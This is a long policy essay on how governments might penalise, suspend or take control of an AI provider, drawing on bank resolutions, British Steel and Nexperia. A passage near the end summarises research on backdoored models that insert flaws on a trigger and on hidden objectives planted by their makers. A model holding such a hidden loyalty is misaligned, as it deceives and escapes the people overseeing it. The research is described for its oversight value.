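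A firm needs much less than a coup to escape a penalty. It may be enough that no employee tells the regulator about the offence, which is hard to guarantee while firms still have human staff. The public knows about the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI because employees described them to a journalist, and some said they feared executives would choose profits over safety. If AI systems ran the experiments and kept the records, fewer people would know what an unreleased model could do. Regulators would lose witnesses at a time when they could no longer test the strongest models themselves.

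Employees can also obstruct the state. Some Pentagon staff dragged out the removal of Claude, and AI that obeyed the Pentagon would not have done that. Replacing staff with AI could therefore make enforcement easier, unless the AI follows its developer's instructions in a dispute with the state. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, which would make a secret loyalty to one of them less dangerous.

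### Could one company outgrow the rest?

Davidson makes a further argument in *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative size stays the same. But if AI does most of the work and research, a larger economy might also grow faster, because it can afford more chips and therefore more AI workers. A simple version of this is

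$$\frac{1}{Y}\frac{dY}{dt}=aY$$

where Y is output and a is a constant. With a at 0.1, an economy of size 2 starts out growing by 20% a year and one of size 1 by 10%. After four years they have reached 10 and about 1.7. The leader's share of their combined output has risen from 67% to 86%, and it hasn't attacked or robbed anyone.

A company that grew like this might eventually be able to ignore any fine, but it would start as a small part of the economy. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 0.2% of American GDP. To match the rest of the economy, its revenue would have to double about nine times relative to everyone else's. That would take roughly four years at the 47% a quarter it had just reported, a rate no company has sustained near that size. The company would also need chips, land and power from other businesses, which would profit from its growth unless it took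 them over. And it would have to keep its methods secret, or competitors would grow the same way.

### What force can and can't do

However capable a model is, it runs in buildings that a government can find. The cluster of 100,000 chips described earlier needs at least 130 megawatts of power, and the grid operator can disconnect the lines that supply it. Police can enter a data centre, as they entered X's office in Paris. The owner may have copied the model abroad, but the copy is of limited use without a similar number of chips there.

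A government that is able to stop a company may still be unwilling to. In the country with one dominant supplier, cutting the power also shuts down the tax office, and a three-month shutdown still costs 120. Force therefore helps most against a company that defies an order the government can afford. It doesn't help inspectors much, because they can't tell from outside a data centre which model is running in it.

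Pessimists have to assume that one developer's lead will grow from weeks to years. The public scores up to June 2026 are evidence against that, though they leave out unreleased models. Pessimists also assume that governments will hand essential work to the leader without keeping a substitute, but governments can still choose to keep one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly argues, more generally, that delegating work to AI does not by itself take control away from people, who may keep the right to decide, ways to replace the system and institutions that can change the arrangement.

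People who think the state could rely on force against an AI company have to assume that the police and the grid operator can work without the company's systems and would follow orders. That is very likely true today. They also have to assume that ministers would accept the loss of the company's services, which is plausible where three companies compete but much less so where one company keeps the courts' records.

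## How have governments taken control of a company while keeping its service running?

Cutting the power to a data centre stops the service as well as the owners' income. In other industries, governments have sometimes kept the service running by removing the owners and letting the staff and machines continue working.

In the enforcement game, if the government suspended a supplier that had no substitute, the company would lose 100 and the state 40, too much for the government to accept to stop a harm of 15. If the government instead takes the company from its owners, they still lose 100, but the staff keep working and the state loses only 8 in the handover, so the threat is credible. Keeping the state's loss that low is difficult because the owners may control something the service needs, such as cash or a factory abroad.

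### Taking over a bank in a weekend

Governments have planned such takeovers in most detail for banks. Under a resolution regime, planning starts while the bank is healthy. The bank must explain which of its functions are vital, which subsidiaries perform them and how the authorities could keep them going. Regulators can order it to simplify its structure if the plan wouldn't work. The largest banks must also issue enough loss-absorbing bonds.

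EU authorities can act when a bank is failing or likely to fail, no private rescue is available in time, and the public interest requires action. They prefer to act on a Friday evening, so that they have until Monday morning to finish.

After taking over a bank, a government can move the deposits and sound loans to a bridge bank, a temporary bank it controls. The old shareholders keep their claim on whatever remains in the old bank, usually bad loans and debts. The law briefly stops trading partners from cancelling their contracts just because of the takeover.

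Alternatively, the authorities can keep the bank running without splitting it up, by turning its bonds into shares. Suppose a bank has assets of 100, deposits of 85, bonds of 10 and shareholders' equity of 5, and loses 8 on bad loans. The first 5 of the loss wipes out the shareholders, and the bondholders bear the other 3. The authorities convert the bondholders' remaining 7 into new shares. The bank now has assets of 92, deposits of 85 and equity of 7. It has more equity than before the loss, and depositors have lost nothing.

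Finally, the authorities sell the bridge bank to a competitor or return the converted bank to its new shareholders. Creditors can claim compensation if they end up worse off than in an ordinary insolvency.

### Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse

Customers of Silicon Valley Bank, which served many technology start-ups, withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023 and tried to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. California's regulator closed the bank that day. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American deposits up to $250,000, took it over and at first planned to give larger depositors only part of their money immediately.

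Most of the bank's deposits were above the insurance limit, and start-ups warned that they couldn't pay their staff. On Sunday the government used an exception for risks to the whole financial system to protect every deposit. A bridge bank opened on Monday, and First Citizens, another American bank, bought most of it two weeks later. The government did not protect the shareholders, and the top managers lost their jobs. The FDIC first estimated its loss at about $20 billion and charged other banks for the cost of protecting the uninsured deposits.

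The handover worked almost as planned, but the government changed who paid for it. Fearing runs on other banks, officials spared large depositors, who were supposed to bear some of the risk.

On 19 March 2023, after months of customer withdrawals from Credit Suisse, the Swiss government arranged for a rival bank, UBS, to buy it for 3 billion francs. The government chose the sale over an existing plan that would have wiped out Credit Suisse's shareholders and converted more than 50 billion francs of its bonds into new shares. An emergency decree removed the shareholders' right to vote on the merger. The central bank offered huge loans, and the state promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses on certain assets. UBS gave up that guarantee in August without having used it.

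Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, argued that using the plan in a panic could have set off an international financial crisis. Her fear is hard to dismiss, because nobody had tried it on a bank of that size. But the authorities had written the plan for such a panic.

Credit Suisse's branches opened as usual on Monday. Its shareholders got about 60% less than Friday's closing price, and the regulator wrote off about 16 billion francs of the bank's riskiest bonds. Bondholders normally lose money only after shareholders have lost everything. In October 2025 a Swiss court found that the write-off lacked a sufficient legal basis, and the regulator appealed.

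### Bulb and special administration

Britain has an insolvency procedure called special administration for companies that supply energy, water and some other essential services. The administrator's first duty is to keep the service running, whereas an ordinary administrator works mainly for the creditors. The government can lend the money needed to keep the service running.

When a small energy supplier fails, the regulator normally moves its customers to a competitor. Nearly 30 British suppliers failed after wholesale prices soared in 2021, but Bulb had about 1.6 million customers, too many for any competitor to take on at short notice. A court put Bulb into special administration that November. Its customers kept their supply and their credit balances, and Octopus Energy took over the business 13 months later.

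In November 2022 official forecasters expected the cost to be £6.5 billion, but four months later Parliament's spending watchdog put the net cost at £246 million. The government had chosen not to buy energy in advance at fixed prices, so its bill depended on market prices, which then fell. If they had risen, the same procedure would have looked like an expensive failure. In 2024 Octopus said it had repaid almost £3 billion.

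Bulb's shareholders lost their investment, but its chief executive stayed until the following summer on a salary of £250,000, which angered some politicians. An administrator who needs to keep a service running may have to pay the managers who got the company into trouble.

### Why public bodies seldom step in

A step-in right lets a customer take over running a service from its supplier. British public contracts often include one, typically for emergencies or serious failures. If the supplier is to blame, the customer can deduct its extra costs from the supplier's fees.

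Public bodies rarely use these rights, mainly because they hired a supplier to do work they couldn't do themselves. A council that takes over a computer system needs the passwords, software licences and engineers who understand the code. It also becomes responsible for whatever goes wrong next, and the supplier may sue over the costs. Threatening to terminate the contract is usually easier.

One exception was Birmingham prison, which the security company G4S ran under a 15-year contract. Inspectors found in August 2018 that violence and drugs were widespread and that some staff had locked themselves in their offices. The Ministry of Justice took over the same month, sending in a new governor and 30 extra staff and moving out 300 prisoners. It ended the contract the next year, and G4S paid £9.9 million towards the costs.

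The ministry could step in because of how G4S ran the prison, even though the company was solvent. It was unusually well placed to do so because it owned the building and the Prison Service already ran about a hundred other prisons.

### British Steel

In 2025 the British government took control of a steelworks, although two weeks earlier it had no suitable law for doing so. The Chinese company Jingye had bought British Steel in 2020. Jingye said its Scunthorpe plant was losing £700,000 a day, and it turned down £500 million towards cleaner furnaces. In March 2025 it announced plans to close the last two working blast furnaces in Britain.

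Officials advised ministers on 28 March that there was no affordable way to save steelmaking at British Steel's Scunthorpe site. Three days later they learned that orders for raw materials were being cancelled or diverted, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government’s intervention in British Steel’s Scunthorpe site* (2026). A blast furnace that cools down is very expensive to restart, so the government had only days to act.

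Parliament met on Saturday 12 April and passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act in one day. The act let the business secretary give British Steel instructions while its owner, Jingye, kept all the shares. The government barred Jingye's representatives from the site and the accounts, and officials and consultants arrived the same day. The company had an interim chief executive by Monday. On 25 April the plant was still one day away from falling below its minimum stock of iron ore pellets.

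The furnaces kept running, but production was below target almost every week, partly because the equipment was old. By the end of January 2026 the government had spent £377 million, or about £1.3 million a day. The National Audit Office reports that the total could pass £1.5 billion in 2028, and that British Steel does not seem able to repay the money. Officials had estimated that closure would reduce local economic output by up to £802 million over five years and eliminate up to 10,000 jobs. On those figures, the takeover looks expensive unless one puts a high value on making steel from iron ore in Britain.

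The British government controlled British Steel for a time without owning it. The Straits Times' *Britain nationalises struggling British Steel* (2026) reports that after negotiations with Jingye failed, Parliament passed a nationalisation law, and the state took over all the shares on 16 July 2026. The government made the transfer outside working hours to avoid disrupting operations, but it had not yet laid the necessary regulations before Parliament. A minister apologised for this in the Commons debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *British Steel*.

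Jingye has asked for compensation for British Steel. An independent assessor will decide the claim, and the government has indicated that it could reduce or refuse payment, according to Eastern Eye's *Why the UK has taken British Steel back into public ownership*. Jingye paid £70 million for the company in 2020, so even a full refund would be small compared with the cost of running it. Outlook India's *Why Britain's Steel Nationalisation Is Triggering A Diplomatic Row With China* reports that China accused Britain of taking the company by force and warned that investors would lose confidence.

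The takeover of Jingye's plant shows that a government can take control of a large industrial site within a day if the workers stay and the owner can't remove the equipment. It wasn't a penalty, because Jingye had not broken the law by wanting to close a plant that was losing money.

### Nexperia

The Dutch government had less success with Nexperia, which makes simple chips for cars and household electronics. It is based in Nijmegen and belongs to Wingtech, a Chinese group. Nexperia made most of its wafers, the discs of silicon that contain the chips, in Europe, but sent about 70% of its chips to China for finishing.

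On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used the Goods Availability Act for the first time since 1952. He suspected Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, of improperly moving money, technology and production assets abroad, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025). DutchNews' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025) cites court papers showing that American officials had also warned in June that Nexperia might lose access to the American market if Zhang stayed.

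The order let the minister block or reverse decisions, according to a correction to *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner* (Calatayud and Kirby, 2025). It also froze the assets, intellectual property, business and personnel of Nexperia and 30 related entities for a year, according to Yicai Global's *Wingtech Hasn't Fully Regained Control of Nexperia Despite Dutch Gov't Lifting Order*. The order did not put officials in charge of the factories. Separately, some of Nexperia's own board members went to the Enterprise Chamber, a company-law court in Amsterdam. In October the court suspended Zhang and put all but one of the shares under an administrator.

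The Dutch government had said that production could continue unhampered. But The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* reports that China blocked chip exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant and that Honda had to stop making some cars. China lifted the block after Donald Trump met Xi Jinping at the end of October. The Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November, 50 days after issuing it, and called China's steps to restore supplies "a show of goodwill".

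The company stayed split after the order ended because the court's measures remained in force. Nexperia's head office had stopped sending wafers to the Chinese plant, which it accused of ignoring instructions. In February 2026 the court ordered an investigation and found that the split had severely disrupted production. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* stresses that Wingtech's subsidiary still owns the shares and has lost its voting majority only temporarily.

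Each half has since found substitutes for the other. The Chinese unit now buys wafers from Chinese manufacturers. It says it delivered more than 40 billion chips in eleven months, according to *Nexperia China meldet Durchbruch nach niederländischem Lieferstopp* (任, 2026), an article on a Chinese state news site. The Dutch half is expanding in Malaysia and the Philippines. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $355.6 million, over 18% more than in the first, according to Nieuws.nl's *Nexperia is op goede weg met herstel, zegt interim-topman* (2026). That is still about 30% below the quarterly average for 2024, although the 2024 figure covered the whole group.

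The owners have been hurt too. Wingtech's shares lost more than 70% of their value in 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). ABC Color's *Nexperia China asegura que cadena local de producción de chips abarca todos* (2026) reports that in November Nexperia announced a claim of about $2 billion against Wingtech, its own Chinese unit and Zhang.

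On 11 November the court ordered Wingtech to stop interfering and let the court's appointees look for new investors. For most obligations the fine is €5 million per violation or per day, up to €100 million per obligation and €300 million in total, according to a Wingtech filing cited in Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). A daily fine for breaching one obligation would therefore reach its limit after 20 days, and continuing the breach would add no further fine. Wingtech is appealing and says the ruling has no legal effect in China.

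### What made the difference

| Case | Trigger | Speed | Who bore the loss | Did the service continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham prison, 2018 | Dangerous conditions | Within days | G4S, at least in part | Yes, for fewer prisoners |
| Bulb, 2021 | Insolvency | Control at once, sale after 13 months | Shareholders; the public carried the risk | Yes |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | Bank run | One weekend | Shareholders, some creditors and other banks | Yes, from Monday |
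| Credit Suisse, 2023 | Loss of confidence | One weekend | Holders of the riskiest bonds, and shareholders in part | Yes |
| British Steel, 2025 | Planned closure | One day, ownership after 15 months | Taxpayers; Jingye's share is undecided | Yes, below target |
| Nexperia, 2025 | Suspected removal of assets | At once, order suspended after 50 days | Customers, Nexperia and Wingtech's shareholders | Only in part |

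Britain kept its service running better than the Dutch did, even though the Dutch already had a statute and Britain had to write one. British officials could reach all of Scunthorpe's furnaces and could buy ore from anyone, but Nexperia's finishing plant was in China, where a Dutch order had little effect. In the game's terms, the Dutch may have expected a disruption of 8 and got something closer to 40.

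Germany ran into a similar problem in 2022, when it took control of two subsidiaries of the Russian oil company Rosneft and of a gas company linked to Gazprom (ClickOrlando, *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*, 2026). Russia stopped supplying the gas company, but Germany had billions of euros to buy gas elsewhere at a high price. Nexperia's customers couldn't replace its chips within weeks because carmakers have to test each new part.

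The Netherlands has since turned to prevention. According to *Netherlands expands investment screening to AI and biotech* (Stanciuc, 2026), the country will screen investments in six more sectors, including AI and biotechnology, from January 2027.

Someone also has to run the company after a takeover. First Citizens, UBS and Octopus were in the same business as the companies they took over, and the Prison Service knew how to run prisons. British Steel found no private buyer, which is one reason the state is still paying.

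We can learn less from these cases about punishing a healthy company. A failed bank's shares are worth almost nothing, so the state can take them without owing the owners much. If a healthy company is worth 100 and the law requires full compensation, the owners lose control but are paid 100. To punish them, the state would also have to fine the company, say 30, and pay them the remaining 70.

English water law goes a little further than most by letting a court put a water company into special administration for a serious breach of its main duties, even if the company can pay its debts. Nobody used that power in its first 30 years.

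## What would taking control of an AI provider require?

English law allows a court to put a water company into special administration. If a court did the same to an AI company, much of what the service needs would be outside the company's offices. A water company's reservoirs and pipes are all in one region, whereas an AI provider rents many of its chips, often in several countries, and relies on a small group of engineers who know how to repair the system.

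### What keeps the service running

The last column of the table assumes that the provider loses one component and keeps the others. The times are rough estimates, because no government has tried this.

| Component | Who controls it | Could an administrator take it over? | How long would the service last without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | The developer; cloud companies may hold copies | Yes, if a copy is within the court's reach | Until the servers restart |
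| Serving software, which passes requests to the chips | The developer | Yes, along with the weights | Until the servers restart |
| Encryption keys and master passwords | A few employees or a cloud company | Only if the holders cooperate | Hours to months, until something needs unlocking or renewing |
| Chips and cloud contracts | The developer or its cloud company | Owned chips, yes; rented ones, if the contract continues and someone pays | Minutes |
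| Power | The grid operator and the data centre's owner | Usually unnecessary while someone pays the bills | A few days at most, on backup fuel |
| Safety filters, which screen requests and answers | The developer | Yes, with the other software | Indefinitely, but with less protection from the start |
| Customer data | The customers, though the provider stores it | Only within the limits of privacy law | Tools built on that data stop at once |
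| Engineers | The engineers themselves | No | Days or weeks, until a serious fault |

A court can order someone to hand over a password, but if that person refuses or has left the country, the files stay locked. Once the administrator has access, the weights are easy to secure. Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, which the administrator, or a thief, could copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 19 minutes.

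A cloud company may also be able to run a developer's model. According to Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, its service for renting out other developers' models, Amazon copies the model and its serving software into accounts that the developer can't enter. Amazon could presumably keep the model running for a while without the developer's staff, if its contract or a court allowed it. An order to the cloud company might therefore protect customers better than an order to the developer.

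### One takeover, from Friday evening to the third month

Suppose a country has a law that lets a court appoint an administrator to an AI company after a serious offence, and a provider has hidden a failed safety test. The health service uses the provider's model to sort referrals and draft letters to patients, and the defence ministry runs a separate copy on a classified network to look for flaws in military software.

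Officials draft the order on a computer system that the provider doesn't run, and a judge signs it at 6 p.m. on Friday. They deliver it to the provider, its bank and its cloud supplier at the same moment. The directors lose their authority. Within 15 minutes the administrator's technicians have closed the executives' accounts and blocked anyone from deleting files.

They leave the engineers' accounts open and check what else depends on the accounts they closed. A program that renews a security certificate may run under the technical director's account. If nobody notices, the certificate will expire weeks later and customers will lose their connection.

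By 8 p.m. the technicians have copied the weights, the filters and the training records to a guarded site. The administrator promises the cloud supplier that the treasury will pay its bills. The service costs $30 million a day to run and normally brings in $36 million. If private customers leave and income falls by a third, the treasury has to cover a shortfall of $6 million a day, or $540 million over 90 days.

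When the administrator takes over at midnight, the hospitals' AI service continues without interruption. The defence ministry's copy also keeps running, because it has no connection to the company's servers. However, the administrator's team can't enter the ministry's building without security clearance. Unless the government has already cleared a deputy for this job, nobody can check whether the company's staff have changed that copy.

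The administrator spends most of the weekend trying to keep the engineers. Of the company's 3,000 employees, 60 know how to keep the model running. The administrator offers each of them half a million dollars to stay for six months. This costs $30 million, the same as five days of the treasury's subsidy.

On Monday morning demand rises, and the administrator finds that she can't yet direct two fifths of the chips. They are in a data centre abroad, whose owner wants a local court's approval before taking instructions from her. Many countries have procedures for recognising a foreign insolvency administrator, but they may not apply them to one appointed by a court to punish a solvent company. Meanwhile, she puts the health service first in the queue and slows down everyone who uses the free version.

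In the second week, users share a way to bypass the safety filters, and the engineers block it within a day. By the sixth week, 20 of the 60 engineers have resigned. The administrator has stopped all changes to the model except repairs. Outside testers have repeated the failed safety test and are now checking a correction.

After three months the model is about 3.5 points behind its rivals, if the best score on Epoch AI's index keeps rising by 14 points a year. The health service hardly notices, but the defence ministry has begun moving its work to a supplier with a newer model. The administrator now has to sell the company or return it to its owners on conditions. If she waits much longer, she will have to resume training new models, which costs far more than running an old one and requires researchers she may not be able to keep.

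A takeover is worth ordering only if it harms the state less than the offence does. In the enforcement game, the state lost 40 when it suspended a supplier without a substitute, and 15 from the offence. If a takeover preserves a share s of the service, the state loses 40(1 − s), so s must be above 62.5%. With three fifths of the chips and no way to ration them, the administrator would preserve only 60% of the service, just below that threshold.

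### Which existing laws come closest?

Of the laws governments might try to use today, ordinary bankruptcy law can put a new person in charge of a company. The US Defense Production Act and Britain's regime for critical suppliers to banks let officials give orders to the existing managers. The EU's equivalent of the British regime only lets officials supervise the suppliers.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic unless it accepted the Pentagon's terms. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes two powers in Title I of the Korean War-era act. The government can require a company to fill its orders before anyone else's, and it regularly does so. It can also make a company accept new contracts, and it can allocate goods and services on conditions that the president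 sets, but presidents have rarely used the allocation power since that war.

The act is weakest where a company would have to make something new. Under the default regulations, a company may refuse an order for an item it doesn't supply. Rozenshtein thinks demanding Claude without its contractual restrictions is a close case, since the model would stay the same. Forcing Anthropic to retrain it would look much more like ordering a new product. An expert quoted by Courthouse News points out that no government has used the act to force a company to provide a product it considers unsafe.

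An order to keep serving hospitals would have a stronger legal basis, because the company already sells that service. Such an order could stop a provider from retaliating against a fine by cutting off the state, which would make the fine easier to impose. But the owners would keep the company and its profits. The original act let the president requisition property until Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

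The rest of the act needs regular renewal, so an administrator could hardly rely on it not to lapse in the middle of a takeover. It lapsed in October and November 2025 and was due to expire again on 30 September 2026. A bill described by the Congressional Research Service (2026) would extend it by five years. Trump was still using it on 22 October to open up funding for oil projects, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, gives December as the new expiry date.

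In an American bankruptcy reorganisation the managers usually stay, but a court can replace them with a trustee for fraud or gross mismanagement. Most suppliers can't cancel their contracts merely because the company is bankrupt. The trustee has real control, but creditors can force a company into bankruptcy only if it generally isn't paying its debts, so they can't use this against an offender that keeps paying. The trustee also works for the creditors, and so might drop a hospital contract that loses money.

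American racketeering law lets courts order people to give up their interest in an enterprise, even if it is solvent. Under this law, a court-appointed trustee ran a New Jersey branch of the Teamsters union from 1986, after organised criminals had controlled it. To use the law against an AI provider, prosecutors would have to prove a pattern of serious crimes, and hiding one safety test wouldn't be enough.

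Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, European financial authorities identify the technology suppliers that banks and insurers depend on most, inspect them and recommend changes. The first list of these suppliers, in November 2025, contained 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no specialist AI developer. A supplier that withholds information risks a penalty of up to 1% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is about €550,000 a day, or roughly €100 million over six months. If a supplier ignores a recommendation, national supervisors can as a last resort make banks stop using it, which would cause the disruption that a takeover is meant to avoid.

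Britain's critical third parties regime, which began the same month as DORA, goes further. Once the Treasury has designated a supplier, financial regulators can direct it to do or stop doing something. British Steel's managers had to follow similar instructions in 2025. But the regulators can't install an administrator, and their powers cover only services to financial firms, so a hospital or an army couldn't rely on them. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any suppliers.

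### Proposals to stop, own or copy the models

Detailed public proposals for a receivership or resolution regime for AI companies are hard to find. Most plans would instead let the government stop a model or own part of the company that makes it.

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that Congress let the government block or delay dangerous releases (Quartz, 2026). The rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Using either power on a model that customers already depend on would amount to suspending it.

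Senator Bernie Sanders is preparing a bill that would make the largest AI companies transfer 50% of their shares to the government, according to PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes*. The government would get voting rights and equal representation on their boards. Its directors could block a reckless release without the government having to penalize the company. But the government would also bear half the company's losses, so a suspension that costs the company 100 in the enforcement game would add 50 to the government's disruption cost.

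*Automatic for the people?* (Dolan) recounts that Trump said he and Sanders "aren't that far apart" on economics, though the administration's talks with AI companies were about shares they would give up voluntarily. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) considers outright seizure unlikely in most democracies and suggests that governments take small non-voting stakes in companies that benefit from public computing power or contracts. Such stakes would give the state a share of the profits but no way to run the service. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) wants full public ownership because he regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't hold. According to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, Sam Altman has said that a government project to build human-level AI might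 have been better but "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory".

A more modest idea is escrow, in which a neutral custodian holds a copy of the software and releases it to the customer if the supplier fails. Codekeeper, which sells escrow, concedes in *What the Fable 5 shutdown teaches every business that runs on AI* that a customer can't use a deposit that is months old or lacks half the components. Besides the model's weights, a customer may need its own adapted version of the model, its written instructions and the settings that connect everything to its other systems.

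American law has taken a small step in this direction with a section of the annual defence policy bill that tells the intelligence agencies to draft model contract terms reducing their dependence on a supplier's proprietary information. Tech Policy Press' *The good, bad and really weird AI provisions* points out that the section doesn't require the agencies to use those terms. The Commerce Department missed a chance to ask for more when it lifted its controls on two Claude models in June 2026. According to Spencer Fane's *When the models move faster than the rules*, Anthropic agreed to share models with the government before release and to provide computing power for joint research, but the department's letter gave customers no protection against another shutdown.

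### Departing staff and ageing copies

A company can lose its engineers quickly. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. A government administrator might face a similar revolt, especially if the staff admired the executives she had removed or owned shares that the takeover made worthless.

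She can offer bonuses and honour the employees' shares while cancelling those of the executives who broke the law. She also needs fewer people than the board did, because she only has to run the present model, while the board wanted a company that could build the next one. But if rivals offer several times what her 60 engineers earn, money may not keep them, and no court will order them to work. Her best source of replacements would then be the cloud company's engineers.

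Escrowed weights become outdated, but a custodian could require a new deposit with each release. Theft is harder to deal with, since every copy is another target for foreign spies. The custodian could encrypt the file and split the key among five institutions, so that any three could open it. A spy would then have to steal the file and key pieces from three institutions. The copy would still be exposed whenever the custodian decrypted it for testing.

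### Abuse of the power, and hidden loyalties

A president who disliked a company's owners would be tempted to use a power to remove them. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that people call for political control in every technological revolution, always arguing that the technology is too powerful to leave alone. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) argues similarly against Sanders's plan and points out that people once thought Facebook would stay dominant unless the government stepped in.

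The Trump administration's record gives these critics some support. The Cato Institute's *Trump Administration's Equity Portfolio Reaches 34 Deals* reports that the administration used its special share in US Steel to make the company keep processing steel at a plant where the company had planned to stop, and that the administration has published no formal legal opinion on its shareholdings. A judge in California also found that the government had punished Anthropic for what the company said about AI.

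A law could limit the danger by listing the offences that justify a takeover and excluding disputes over contract terms. A court would decide whether a takeover was justified. The company would then be run by an administrator independent of ministers, whose powers would end after a fixed time. The administrator could repair the model but not retrain it to serve the government's purposes. But judges are an imperfect safeguard. The appeals court in Washington accepted Hegseth's claim of urgency against Anthropic by two votes to one.

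Even an administrator with every password can't be sure that the model will obey her. A model normally obeys whoever controls the account that issues its instructions, but the former owners might have trained this one to favour them. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour.

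The administrator would have access to the model's weights and training data, which ordinary customers lack and which can help expose a hidden loyalty. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model a secret aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. The experiment used one model whose makers were not trying to defeat an expert search, so former owners might hide a loyalty better. The result is still a good reason to seize the training records on the first night, and to keep the model away from the company's passwords and payments until testers have examined it.

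## Which measures keep penalties believable?

A government that can do without an AI provider can suspend it and carry on, without having to seize its passwords or search its models for hidden loyalties. Some measures make penalties more believable by reducing the disruption they would cause, and others by making it harder for officials to back down. A government can also choose penalties that hurt the people who own and run the company without interrupting the service.

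### A second supplier that works

On 1 May 2026, two months after it decided to drop Claude, the Pentagon announced agreements to put other companies' AI on its classified networks. Noury (2026), in *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*, counts seven companies and reports that the Pentagon did not immediately answer a question about the financial terms. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists Oracle as an eighth company and gives preventing "AI vendor lock" as an aim.

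The Pentagon has less choice than the number of companies suggests, because Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle mainly provide the cloud services on which other companies' models run. An office that loses ChatGPT can replace it with Gemini, but not with a cloud service alone.

Still, the Pentagon found substitutes for Claude. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told CBS that they include open-weight models and that the change had not hampered operations, according to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. Sankar has an interest in saying so, because Palantir runs the Pentagon's Maven platform.

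Toh and Mullins (2026) point out in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that Palantir also owns Maven, although taxpayers funded its development. The military only licenses it. Replacing the models inside Maven therefore did not make Palantir easier to punish. Toh and Mullins want the government to develop and maintain key parts of its own AI infrastructure, particularly its data systems. They accept that this would be inefficient and expensive at first.

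A common objection to having several suppliers is that the state gives up the best system. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to its general AI portal on 31 August. Days later an official told Vincent that work that takes four hours on government systems takes 20 minutes at home with Claude, but blamed missing features, such as agents and access to email. Most of that gap may therefore have little to do with the choice of model.

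Suppose the benefits office pays its AI supplier $10 million a year. It moves a fifth of its claims to a second supplier that charges 30% more, which adds $600,000, and spends another $1 million on maintaining and testing both connections. Its total spending rises by 16%. If the first model misreads 5% of claims and the second 6%, the overall error rate rises from 5% to 5.2%. The office would lose more if it gave up every function that only the better model offers so that either supplier could do all the work. It could instead keep those functions for tasks that can wait.

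A contract with a second supplier helps only if the office can switch to it successfully. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, told the BBC that AI tools are "not just plug and play", MyJoyOnline reports. The office could test the switch by running entirely on its second supplier for one week each quarter. This would also give the regulator an estimate of the disruption cost that didn't come from the company.

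### What the EU's switching rules change

The EU's Data Act has given cloud customers a right to change provider since September 2025. According to the law firm DLA Piper, providers may charge only the direct costs of a move until 12 January 2027, and nothing after that, even for transferring the data out. Customers need to give at most two months' notice. The move should normally take 30 days, though a provider can extend this to seven months for technical reasons.

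These limits would hardly help the benefits office in the earlier example, which spent most of its 14-month move waiting for a security certificate. Certifying the second supplier in advance would help more.

Transfer fees may be a small obstacle. Hogg and Bulla (2026), in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, cite a report for the European Commission that puts one-off transfer costs below 1% of yearly cloud spending. An agency that spends €10 million a year would save less than €100,000 if those costs were waived. They think it costs customers more to reconfigure data, run two systems during the move and pay for duplicate software licences. But the *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority calls fees a key barrier, particularly for small customers and those that store a lot of data. It also found that large customers that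 use several cloud providers still spend most of their cloud budget with one.

Under the Data Act, an agency pays no transfer fee when it leaves its cloud provider. But the provider may still charge for data that moves between two clouds a customer uses in parallel, as *The digital decade and its transformative impact on cloud* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains. An agency that keeps a second cloud up to date as a standby may therefore pay transfer fees every month.

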